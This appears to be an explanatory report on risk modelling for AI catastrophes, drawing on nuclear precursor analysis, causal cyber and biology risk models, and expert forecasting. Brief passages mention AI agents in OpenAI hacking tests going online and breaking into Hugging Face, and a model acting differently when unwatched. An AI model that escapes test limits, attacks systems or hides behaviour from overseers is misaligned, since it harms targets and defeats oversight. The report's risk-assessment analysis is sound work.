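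Consider a nuclear plant that loses its outside power supply and has two emergency generators. In the pooled US records, a generator failed to start in 0.22% of attempts. The other numbers in this example are only illustrative. If both generators fail, a steam-driven pump can cool the core for several hours, until the batteries that control it run out. Suppose the pump fails 5% of the time, which leaves the staff about an hour to restore power, and that they miss this deadline half the time. When the pump works, they miss the later deadline 10% of the time. The event tree then has two branches that end in core damage, with a combined probability of

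0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.12

A fault tree gives the probability that both generators fail. If they fail independently, it is 0.0022², or about 5 in a million. But if 2% of generator failures have a cause that disables both, such as contaminated fuel, it is about 49 in a million, which makes the accident ten times as likely.

### Precursors in nuclear power

In the summer of 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up a programme to apply such models to actual failures. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), its main aim was to evaluate the risk from all operating plants together rather than individually. The programme still runs, and the NRC released its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026) in June.

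For each event, analysts calculate the conditional probability of core damage, which is the chance that the event would have damaged the core. They set the failure probability of whatever failed to 1 and give everything else its usual probability of failing. If a safeguard was broken for a while but wasn't needed during that time, they calculate how much the outage raised the probability of core damage.

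In the example above, the plant might lose outside power on a day when one generator is out for repair. The probability that both generators are unavailable is then the probability that the remaining one fails, 0.22%. Multiplying by 0.12 gives about 270 in a million.

| Event | Core damage probability, per million |
|---|---|
| Outside power lost, both generators ready, independent failures | 0.6 |
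| The same, but 2% of generator failures disable both | 6 |
| Outside power lost, one generator out for repair | 270 |

According to Reyes's *Status of the Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, the regulator counts an event as a precursor if this probability is at least 1 in a million. At 1 in 1,000, the event becomes a "significant" precursor. A simple count of power losses would treat the second and third events in the table alike, although the third is about 45 times as dangerous. Precursor analysis avoids this main weakness of near-miss counts by estimating q separately for each event.

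In 2024, plants submitted 165 event reports, of which analysts screened out 141 and examined 24 as potential precursors (Hunter, 2025, *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*). An earlier NRC report counts 138 precursors in a decade and dates the last significant one to 2002, when the Davis-Besse plant had several degraded conditions at once. If all 138 were below the significant level, their probabilities add up to between 0.00014 and 0.14 expected core-damage accidents. The total therefore depends much more on how severe the worst few precursors were than on how many there were.

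The programme's numbers are only as reliable as the plant models used to calculate them. Engineers can check the generator figure against tens of thousands of attempted starts, but they have far less evidence that the tree includes every important route to core damage.

### Monitoring the assumptions

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson doubts that engineers can estimate these probabilities well enough to choose indicators by them. In *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (2015), she cites comparisons in which different groups assessed the same system and calculated very different accident frequencies. She also lists disasters, including Chernobyl and Fukushima, in systems whose calculated accident probability had been one in a billion or less. Accidents that improbable should almost never happen, so even a short list is worrying, though it can't show how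 often such calculations are wrong because it leaves out the systems that never failed.

Her clearest example is the lithium-ion battery in the Boeing 787. Boeing had assumed one failure per 10 million flight hours, but two happened in the first 52,000. If the assumption had been right, the chance of two or more failures that soon would have been about 1 in 74,000.

Leveson proposes indicators that monitor the assumptions on which a system's safety depends. At the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, where toxic gas escaped in 1984 in one of the worst industrial accidents in history, the operating manual required staff to keep the chemical refrigerated and never to fill the tanks more than halfway. Staff switched off the refrigeration, probably to save money, and raised the temperature alarm's threshold to match, which removed the early warning. An inspector would not have needed statistics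 on how often unrefrigerated tanks leak to see that these assumptions no longer held.

For each assumption, engineers ask whether it could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime, not how likely it is to fail. They decide in advance what to check and what to do if the check fails. They also list planned changes, such as new construction, that should prompt them to recheck the assumption. Leveson contrasts this with the US Space Shuttle programme, which was collecting 600 metrics a month just before it lost the shuttle Columbia, but none that helped to predict the loss.

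This approach would have suited OpenAI's hacking tests before the attack on Hugging Face. The tests relied on agents staying off the internet, so when agents were seen online in late May, that was reason enough to stop the tests, even if nobody could say how likely a break-in was.

The method's weakness is that almost any assumption could fail eventually, so it is hard to know which ones deserve most attention. Leveson answers that rechecking assumptions takes little effort and doesn't commit anyone to expensive safeguards. This is persuasive for an assumption about a tank's temperature, but less so for one such as "the model doesn't behave differently when it thinks nobody is watching", which takes a lot of work to check even once. The method also depends on a hazard analysis to find the assumptions, and that analysis can miss some.

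### From benchmark scores to expected damage

The European Union's code of practice calls for developers of the most advanced AI models to model risks with "state of the art" methods, but doesn't define the term. One candidate comes from SaferAI, a research organisation that works on AI risk management. Its paper *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes how to turn a score on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, into an estimate of yearly damage.

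The modelers first choose scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack. Their categories for cyberattacks allow 560 combinations, so they keep a small set that is plausible and representative. They then split each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt passes every step, and the damage a successful attempt causes. They use historical data and expert review to set these values for attackers who don't use AI.

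To add AI to the causal model, they rank a benchmark's tasks by difficulty and ask experts what would happen if a given task were the hardest that an AI model could reliably solve. For example, how likely would a criminal group with full access to that AI model be to develop a certain kind of malware? Repeating the question for about five tasks gives a curve that maps benchmark performance to the probability of a step. The benchmark then serves as a key risk indicator.

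An invented ransomware scenario shows how the numbers combine:

| Quantity | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 50 | 50 |
| Attempts per group each year | 4 | 6 |
| Probability of getting into the network | 50% | 50% |
| Probability of then installing malware undetected | 40% | 60% |
| Probability of then locking important files | 25% | 25% |
| Damage per successful attack | $3 million | $3 million |
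| Expected damage each year | $30 million | $67.5 million |

Every entry is uncertain, so the experts give a range as well as a best guess. A Monte Carlo simulation then draws a value for each entry from its range, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. This produces a distribution of yearly damage, from which a regulator could read the probability that damage exceeds, say, $1 billion.

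Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine such models. In seven of them, the best AI systems of the time increased the estimated risk. AI helped attackers attack more often and succeed more often, and no single factor dominated across the scenarios. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet.

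The methodology paper acknowledges that data on harm from AI are too scarce to validate the models properly, but it reports a small test of the review process. The researchers falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to an expert reviewer, together with the reasons for them, and he objected to all three. This is evidence that a reviewer can notice planted errors, at least in a field with a long record of attacks. It doesn't show that he would notice an error that he and the researchers had both made.

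### Representing dependence with Bayesian networks

Multiplying the steps' average probabilities is wrong if the same underlying fact affects several of them. An AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it evade detection. Suppose there is an even chance that a new model is strong or weak at hacking. A strong model gives an attacker a 60% chance at each of five steps, and a weak one gives 10%. The average is 35%, so someone who assumed that the steps were independent would estimate the chance of passing all five as 0.35⁵, or 0.5%. The correct figure is

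½ × 0.6⁵ + ½ × 0.1⁵ = 3.9%

which is over seven times as high.

A Bayesian network represents this kind of dependence as a diagram. Each uncertain quantity is a node, arrows run from each node to those it directly influences, and a table gives each node's probabilities for every combination of its inputs. In the example, an arrow would run from the model's hacking ability to each of the five steps. When new evidence arrives, such as a benchmark result, applying Bayes' rule updates the probabilities for the ability node and all the steps that depend on it.

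*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes using Bayesian networks to decide when an AI model has crossed a risk threshold. In Jackson and colleagues' proposal, the network would include defences as well as attackers' abilities, and would calculate the probability that a threat exceeds a set level of risk. A high enough probability could trigger an audit or a pause in deployment. SaferAI's cyber models also use Bayesian networks, but they follow individual attacks step by step. This proposal aims to represent the wider system of attack and defence.

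The proposal sets out a research direction and its gaps. To use it, researchers would need to build a large network and fill in its probability tables. A node with three yes-or-no inputs needs 8 probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024. Standard networks also can't contain loops, so they have difficulty representing attackers who change tactics after defenders respond to them.

### A trial of one link

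Researchers can test a single step even if they can't test the whole causal chain. In models of biological risk, one important step is whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. By mid-2025, leading AI models were outperforming experts on benchmarks about laboratory protocols and troubleshooting, which suggested they might help novices a lot.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. For eight weeks, participants worked alone on tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Staff who assessed the samples didn't know which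 group had produced them.

The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed all three. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial is compatible with AI making success much less likely or more than twice as likely.

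Before the results were known, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without. The 27% was far too high. If it had been right, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about one in a million. But the predicted ratio between the groups, 2.25, lies inside the trial's interval. By the formula in the opening section, detecting a ratio of that size takes about 51 successes, and the trial had nine. At the observed success rate, the trial would have needed over 850 participants to reach 51.

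The less demanding outcomes were more favourable to AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a hierarchical model and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

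They suggest that novices may not recognise wrong answers or know what to ask next. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because laboratory technique is easier to learn by watching. A risk model that predicted laboratory success directly from benchmark scores would have overestimated it at this step.

The trial tests only part of the route to a biological attack. The laboratory was already equipped, and participants didn't have to obtain materials secretly or combine the tasks into a complete project. The trial also tests only the AI models of that summer, and participants had GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks.

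### How errors build up along the chain

Suppose a model has five links and we are 90% sure that each probability is within a factor of 3 of our estimate. The uncertainty in their product depends on whether the errors are related. If they are independent, some will be too high and others too low, so they partly cancel. On a logarithmic scale, assuming the errors follow a bell curve, the combined uncertainty grows with the square root of the number of links. The product is then uncertain by a factor of

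3^√5 ≈ 12

If the errors all have the same direction and size, the factor is 3⁵, or 243. With a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, it is about 70.

For a best estimate of 1 in 10,000, the range is about 1 in 120,000 to 1 in 860 if the errors are independent, but about 1 in 2.4 million to 1 in 41 if they are fully dependent. A regulator might consider the low end of the second range negligible and the high end intolerable.

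Errors may well be related, because the same experts often estimate several links and share the same view of how capable AI is. If they underestimate how much it helps attackers, they will probably do so at every step. Jackson and colleagues note that most current AI risk models nevertheless treat parameters as independent. Representing the relationships takes many more numbers, since five parameters form 10 pairs and ten form 45. Analysts may be so unsure of these numbers that adding them does not improve the estimate.

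Estimates of how the risks of two AI models compare can be much more certain than estimates of either model's total risk. If two models would cause a catastrophe by the same route and differ only at the second link, the ratio of their risks is the ratio of their values of p₂. Errors in the other four links cancel, even if they are large. If each value of p₂ is uncertain by a factor of 3 and the errors are independent, the ratio is uncertain by a factor of about 4.7, and by less if the errors are similar. A developer may therefore have good reason to believe one model is riskier than another without knowing how risky either is.

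### Routes that are missing from the model

A risk model covers only the routes to harm that its builders included. If its estimates for those routes are right, the total is a lower bound on the risk. Jackson and colleagues report that participants in a workshop of 22 experts thought many current methods may in effect produce lower bounds. Lower bounds are useful for deciding which dangers to reduce first, but showing that an AI system is safe requires an upper bound.

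An indicator is also less valuable than the causal model implies if the model omits some routes to an accident. Suppose the modelled routes have a combined risk of 1 in 10,000 and the missing ones 3 in 10,000. A safeguard that halves only the modelled risks removes an eighth of the total risk, although the model shows it removing half.

A causal model can be accurate about one route to harm and still miss others, such as the attack on Hugging Face. SaferAI's nine cyber models all concern people who misuse AI, and each estimate starts with the number of attackers. No human attacker directed the agents that broke into Hugging Face, so the nine models could estimate criminals' use of AI perfectly and still give no warning of such an attack.

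One way to find more routes to harm is to search systematically instead of starting from familiar scenarios. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) examines how an AI system's capabilities, knowledge and means of acting on the world could each contribute to harm. It also works backwards from possible harms to the conditions that would allow them. This should leave fewer routes undiscovered, but nobody can count those that remain.

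### The chance that the model is wrong

Even a model that gives a very low probability of catastrophe may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the probability we want is

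P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a model gives a probability of 1 in a million, has a 1% chance of being wrong, and would leave a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it were. Then

P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000011

The risk is about 11 in a million, and over 90% of it comes from the possibility that the model is wrong. Refining the model until it gives 1 in a billion would still leave a risk of about 10 in a million.

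A 1% chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. It is much harder to justify a number for the chance of catastrophe if the model is wrong. Changing that number from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 raises the total risk from 11 to 101 in a million, and we have little basis for choosing between the two inputs.

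One example is a particle collider in New York. Some people feared that it might create a form of matter that would convert the whole Earth into more of the same matter, and a safety analysis put the chance below 2 in a billion a year. The analysis took about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed, far more than the risk it calculated. After the collider had run for five years, two researchers noticed that the analysis hadn't accounted for the fact that only people on surviving planets can do such calculations. When they corrected this flaw, the estimated risk was even lower.

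Allowing for mistakes in a risk model matters most when a developer uses the model to claim that a system is extremely safe. An estimate of 1 in a million can overstate the risk by at most 1 in a million, but it can understate it by far more. When the estimate is moderate, such as a 10% chance of a major cyberattack, a mistake could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower, so allowing for mistakes may change little.

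A second argument can reduce the problem if it is independent of the first. If both yield a catastrophe risk of 1 in a million and each has a 1% chance of being wrong, both are wrong in only 1 in 10,000 cases. With the same 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe in those cases, the total risk falls from 11 to about 1.1 in a million. Physicists used this approach when they gave several separate reasons why the Large Hadron Collider would not create a black hole that destroyed the Earth. Two AI risk models built by people with the same assumptions would provide much less reassurance.

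### Making use of an uncertain model

Defenders of causal models don't claim that their numerical estimates are precise. Murray and colleagues argue that publishing the estimates lets experts find where they disagree, which is hard when everyone just calls a risk "significant". A developer who releases an AI model without calculating its risk has still judged the risk acceptable, but has given others nothing specific to criticise. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) accepts that precise numbers aren't always feasible or appropriate, and describes semi-quantitative estimates as an alternative.

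Jackson and colleagues recommend building several models with different structures. If the same safeguard comes out best in all of them, a developer can choose it even though the models give different estimates of the total risk. Weather forecasters also combine models, and give more weight to those that have predicted better. They can do this because they find out every day whether it rained. Nobody can weight models of AI catastrophe by how well they have predicted catastrophes. Agreement between models is also weak evidence if they omit the same routes to catastrophe.

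Developers can at least find out which links deserve testing by varying each number over its plausible range and seeing how much the result changes. An error in a number that barely affects the result does little harm, but a trial like Hong and colleagues' may be worth running when the effect is large. Jackson and colleagues also propose recording the evidence for each assumption, so that someone checks which assumptions still hold when a more capable AI model is released or a new kind of attack appears. This is close to Leveson's method, applied to the risk model itself.

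A more direct test is to compare the model's predictions with data on smaller, more frequent harms, as Ord and colleagues suggest. If a cyber risk model predicts that AI will increase ransomware damage tenfold and yearly losses barely change, the model is wrong somewhere. The test is difficult because estimates of damage vary widely between sources and reports often don't record whether the attackers used AI. As more attackers use AI, researchers will also find it harder to estimate how much damage there would have been without it.

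If the model's prediction for ransomware came true, we would have reason to trust the causal links that ransomware shares with a larger attack, such as getting into a company's network. We would learn little about the links found only in the larger attack, such as keeping a national power grid down for weeks while engineers try to restore it. For those, we would still have to rely on experts' estimates of something none of them has seen.

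## Expert judgement about events no one has seen

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from people with relevant knowledge. Analysts use it when they lack data, and that same lack of data makes the experts' answers hard to check, as *Expert Elicitation* points out. One remedy is to test the experts on questions whose answers the analyst already knows. This works well for ordinary quantities, but much less well for a disaster that an expert considers very unlikely.

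### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke developed the best-known method of this kind, the classical model, in the 1980s. It treats each expert as a statistical hypothesis that data can contradict (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019). The analyst asks target questions about the unknown quantities, and seed questions from the same field whose answers are known or soon will be. The expert answers each question with a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. An expert who answers 10, 40 and 200 for the number of ransomware attacks on hospitals last year thinks there is a 5% chance that the number was below 10 and a 5% chance it was above 200.

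The three percentiles divide the possible values into four intervals. If the expert is well calibrated, 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values should fall in them. To measure the mismatch, the analyst calculates

D = 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

where N is the number of seed questions, sᵢ is the share of true values that fell in interval i, and pᵢ is the share that should have. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a D at least this large by chance, which comes from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

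Experts could protect their calibration by giving uselessly wide ranges, so the method also scores how informative they are. The analyst chooses a background range wide enough to hold every expert's answers and calculates

Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ)

where rᵢ is the share of the background range that interval i takes up. The average over all questions is the information score. An expert's weight is proportional to calibration times information, but experts whose calibration is below a cutoff get no weight. The analyst can choose the cutoff that gives the combined forecast the best score on the seed questions.

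Suppose three experts answer 20 seed questions, the cutoff is 0.05, and their 90% ranges sit in the middle of the background range:

| Expert | True values in the four intervals | Calibration | Share of background inside the 90% range | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1, 8, 10, 1 | 0.97 | A quarter | 0.95 | 91% |
| Ben | 4, 6, 6, 4 | 0.006 | A tenth | 1.76 | 0% |
| Carla | 0, 10, 10, 0 | 0.24 | Half | 0.37 | 9% |

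Ben sounds the most precise, but eight of the 20 true values fell outside his 90% ranges, and a well-calibrated expert would miss about two. If there had been only ten seed questions and his answers had fallen in the same proportions, his calibration score would be 0.10 and he would keep some weight. Writing enough good seed questions takes work, and Hanea and Nane call the method fairly demanding in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*.

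### Does weighting beat a simple average?

In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke compared performance weights with equal weights in 33 professional studies conducted between 2006 and 2015. Performance weights did better in 32 of them. This comparison is biased toward performance weights because it used the same seed questions to set the weights and to evaluate the result.

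A fair test would require the answers to the target questions, which researchers rarely learn. They therefore split the seed questions, set the experts' weights on one part and test them on the rest. *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke, 2013) discusses several attempts to do this. The split can bias the result. If an analyst removes one seed question at a time, the experts who did badly on that question get more weight in the combined forecast used to answer it.

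Colson and Cooke set the weights on 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the other 20%. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies on a score that multiplies calibration by information, a result that would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tries. But the performance-weighted forecasts were less well calibrated than the equally weighted ones, and scored higher because they were much narrower. The narrower range may be worth the loss of calibration when estimating the cost of a bridge, but a range that is too narrow could do more harm when deciding whether an AI model is safe to release.

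### Why tiny probabilities are almost untestable

The classical model checks whether 5% of true values fall below an expert's 5th percentile. A forecast that a catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance is much harder to check.

Suppose two forecasters answer the same questions about unlikely events. One always says 1% and the other always says 0.1%. Each time an event doesn't happen, the odds shift towards the 0.1% forecaster by a factor of only 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009. Each time one does, they shift towards the 1% forecaster by a factor of 10. If we start at even odds and want to reach 20 to 1, the logarithms of these factors must add up to ln 20, or about 3.0.

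If the 1% forecaster is right, the average evidence from one question is

0.01 × ln 10 + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999) = 0.0141

so we need about 213 questions. If the 0.1% forecaster is right, the average is

0.999 × ln(0.999/0.99) − 0.001 × ln 10 = 0.0067

and we need about 445. To tell 50% from 5%, which is also a tenfold difference, we would need only four to six. To tell 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 100,000, we would need roughly 21,000 to 45,000.

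A researcher could collect 445 questions about unlikely events in sport, weather and politics. The questions would have to be independent, which rules out asking several about the same war. The result would also show only how well the forecasters judge unlikely events in those fields, where they can look up how often such events have happened.

People's estimates of tiny probabilities are unstable too. People often treat a very unlikely event as impossible, according to *Input sought on next steps for the XPT*, a post about a large 2022 forecasting tournament. In public surveys for that tournament, the median estimate of the risk of human extinction was 5% with one wording of the question and 1 in 15 million with another.

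### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The best evidence on how well people forecast catastrophic risks comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants forecast threats from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and tried to persuade each other. Some were experts and others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts.

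The experts put the probability of human extinction by 2100 from any cause at 6%, and the superforecasters put it at 1%, according to 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview with one of the organisers. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion barely changed either group's forecasts, although the forecasters had incentives to share their best arguments. The experts were more pessimistic, especially about AI. Who took part may explain some of the gap, since 42% of the experts but only 9% of the superforecasters had attended meetups of effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about AI.

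By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* checked the forecasts against them. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than members of the public. Individual superforecasters and experts, however, were no more accurate than rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but not clearly more accurate than the trend rule.

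Both groups underestimated AI. The table gives the probabilities they had assigned to what AI systems went on to achieve:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a mathematics test | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

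The four outcomes are not independent, because faster progress in language models probably explains them all. If we treated them as independent and multiplied the probabilities in each column, the results would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. If we count them as a single surprise, the ratio is closer to 2.5 to 1. This evidence concerns the pace of AI progress and doesn't show who is right about the danger that follows.

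FRI also checked whether accuracy on the 38 questions correlated with beliefs about long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero, so the most accurate forecasters were about as worried as the rest. This is a weak test because 38 answers give a noisy measure of each person's skill. The noise could hide a real relationship, as with the airlines' death rates.

### The 2026 panel

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) now regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked for the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's population died within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers for a slow scenario, in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best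 humans at mental and physical tasks.

| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The experts behind these medians disagree a lot. Across the panel's forecasts in general, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) attributes about half of the variation to each expert's own uncertainty and half to differences between experts. Asking more experts would make the median more stable but would not show which experts are right.

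The wording of questions has also caused trouble. In an early survey, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked panel members to predict how the panel would later describe AI progress, then reported the answers as if they were probabilities of that progress. The two can differ, because someone who is sure that progress will be moderate may still expect a quarter of the panel to call it rapid. According to a comment on FRI's *Introducing LEAP*, FRI corrected the report after critics objected.

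The panel's forecasts of smaller harms will be easier to check. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Both groups gave a one in four chance that such an event, if it happens, would come by 2031, which for the experts implies roughly a 16% chance by then.

### Asking what an indicator would change

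Forecasters can also estimate how much an indicator should matter. The researcher asks for the probability of a disaster, and then for the same probability if the indicator reaches a stated value. The estimates for when the indicator reaches that value and when it does not, weighted by the probability of each case, must average to the original estimate. Suppose a forecaster puts the probability of a disaster at 2%, gives the indicator a 10% chance of reaching the value, and would raise the estimate to 6.5% if it did. The forecaster must then lower the estimate to 1.5% if it does not.

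In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters to find indicators that would change people's minds about AI, and arranged the answers as simplified Bayesian networks. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study reports initial evidence that the interviews produced more informative questions than existing methods did. A question is informative here if its answer should change a forecaster's estimate a lot, which makes it useful for learning what forecasters believe, whether or not those beliefs are true.

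A larger study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, reports forecasts from 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. The median expert gave a 0.3% chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. This estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test, and to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. Protection against misuse of the models and mandatory screening of DNA orders lowered the 1.25% estimate to 0.4%.

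Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 matched them by April 2025, within months of the survey. Participants who stood by their earlier answers should then have raised their estimate to about 1.5%.

A later survey suggests that forecasters did not. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about the trial in which novices did laboratory work with and without AI. o3 had matched the virologists at least four months before the survey. The median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%, even though the definition now also included outbreaks that cost $1 trillion. The two panels differed, so we can't say that anyone changed their mind. Still, the result gives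 reason to doubt that experts can say in advance how an indicator will affect their own estimates, let alone the risk.

The middle half of the 77 estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Virologists predicted the trial's results least accurately. Their median forecast was that 40% of novices with AI would complete the core tasks, while the superforecasters' median was 16% and the actual rate was 5.2%. The differences between groups could be due to chance. After learning the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell to 0.2%.

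Their estimates also moved closer together. Parry and colleagues suggest that this was because of the results and the chance to see each other's forecasts. But greater agreement doesn't necessarily mean greater accuracy, and nobody can check how accurate these estimates are.

The respondents treated the trial as an indicator. If a repeat with newer models found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without, their median estimate of outbreak risk would roughly double, to 0.7%. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* similarly estimates that the yearly risk of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI enabled another 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed this estimate in a survey that FRI helped to run, so its rough agreement with FRI's own studies is not independent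 confirmation.

### Human and simulated experts on benchmark scores

In SaferAI's cyber risk models, experts link a benchmark score to each step of an attack. For one of the nine models, Murray and colleagues recruited nine cybersecurity experts. Each expert gave a best guess and a range for every quantity, discussed disagreements with the others, and then estimated again.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. This is partly because AI can at most double the success rate of a step that already succeeds half the time, but could multiply the number of attackers by ten or a hundred. The experts also disagreed more as the benchmark tasks got harder, so their estimates were least reliable for the most capable AI models.

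Few people know both AI and a particular field of risk well, so SaferAI also used language models to simulate experts, each with a different persona. The simulated experts' probabilities were close to the human ones. Their estimates of quantities often showed a much smaller effect from AI, which made their estimates of total risk lower, and the gap widened with harder tasks. The simulated estimates also had less uncertainty than the human ones, especially for highly capable AI.

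We can't tell from this comparison which group was closer to the truth. A language model learns from human writing, so it could agree with experts because it has absorbed the same mistakes. Asking one model to answer under several personas also doesn't produce independent opinions. Its narrow ranges would get a high information score in Cooke's method, but Ben's did too. Researchers could give the simulated experts seed questions whose answers became known only after the model's training ended, since it might have memorized earlier answers.

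### Separating the storytellers from the underwriters

Experts can only estimate the probability of events that someone has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a process for thinking of more such events. One team writes detailed stories of catastrophes that have never happened. Insurance underwriters, who price risks for a living, then estimate how likely each one is and how much damage it would do. Decision-makers combine the results, and the process starts again.

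The mathematics comes from insurance. If N(t) is the number of catastrophes up to time t and Zᵢ is the loss from the i-th, the total loss is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

Carpenter and colleagues divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. Suppose the three groups carry expected losses of $2 billion, $5 billion and $3 billion a year. An analyst who uses only the historical record would estimate $2 billion. If underwriters price the imagined events correctly, the estimate rises to $7 billion, still short of the true $10 billion. Each time someone imagines a new scenario, some risk moves from the third group to the second.

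One proposal is to keep the scenario writers independent of the underwriters. There is a good psychological reason for this. A vivid story feels more likely as it gains detail, although every added detail makes it less likely. A story with ten details, each with an 80% chance of being right given the ones before it, has only an 11% chance of being right in full. Writers who also set the price may therefore overestimate the chance of their own story. Underwriters have a different problem. They have to price the whole class of similar events that the story represents, and someone has to decide how wide that class is.

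The proposal's precedent is American terrorism insurance. In 2024, a federal programme asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spread radioactive caesium over Atlanta. The request quoted in the paper asks only about losses, which insurers can estimate reasonably because they know which buildings they cover near the bomb. They have no comparable data on how often somebody will set off such a bomb, and for AI catastrophes the underwriters would have to estimate the frequency too. Carpenter and colleagues accept that their process cannot eliminate this deep uncertainty.

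### Does near-term success earn trust about catastrophe?

Some philosophers and economists have doubted that we can assign probabilities to unique events. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, note the counterargument that every event is unique in some way, and show that people can improve their forecasts of unique political events. Some of the habits that help, such as starting from base rates and revising forecasts in small steps, should also help with catastrophes. If we ignore track records, we have to choose between experts by job title or confidence, which are hardly better guides.

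The case against relying on track records is that success on near-term questions may not carry over to events that have never happened. FRI explains that the simple rules did well in its tournament partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not occur. A forecaster who always predicts no change will score well on such questions but miss every unprecedented disaster. Forecasters also get feedback on near-term questions, whereas nobody has feedback on forecasts of extinction. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a research proposal for better tournaments, starts from the problem that we have no reliable way to weigh conflicting claims about the long run.

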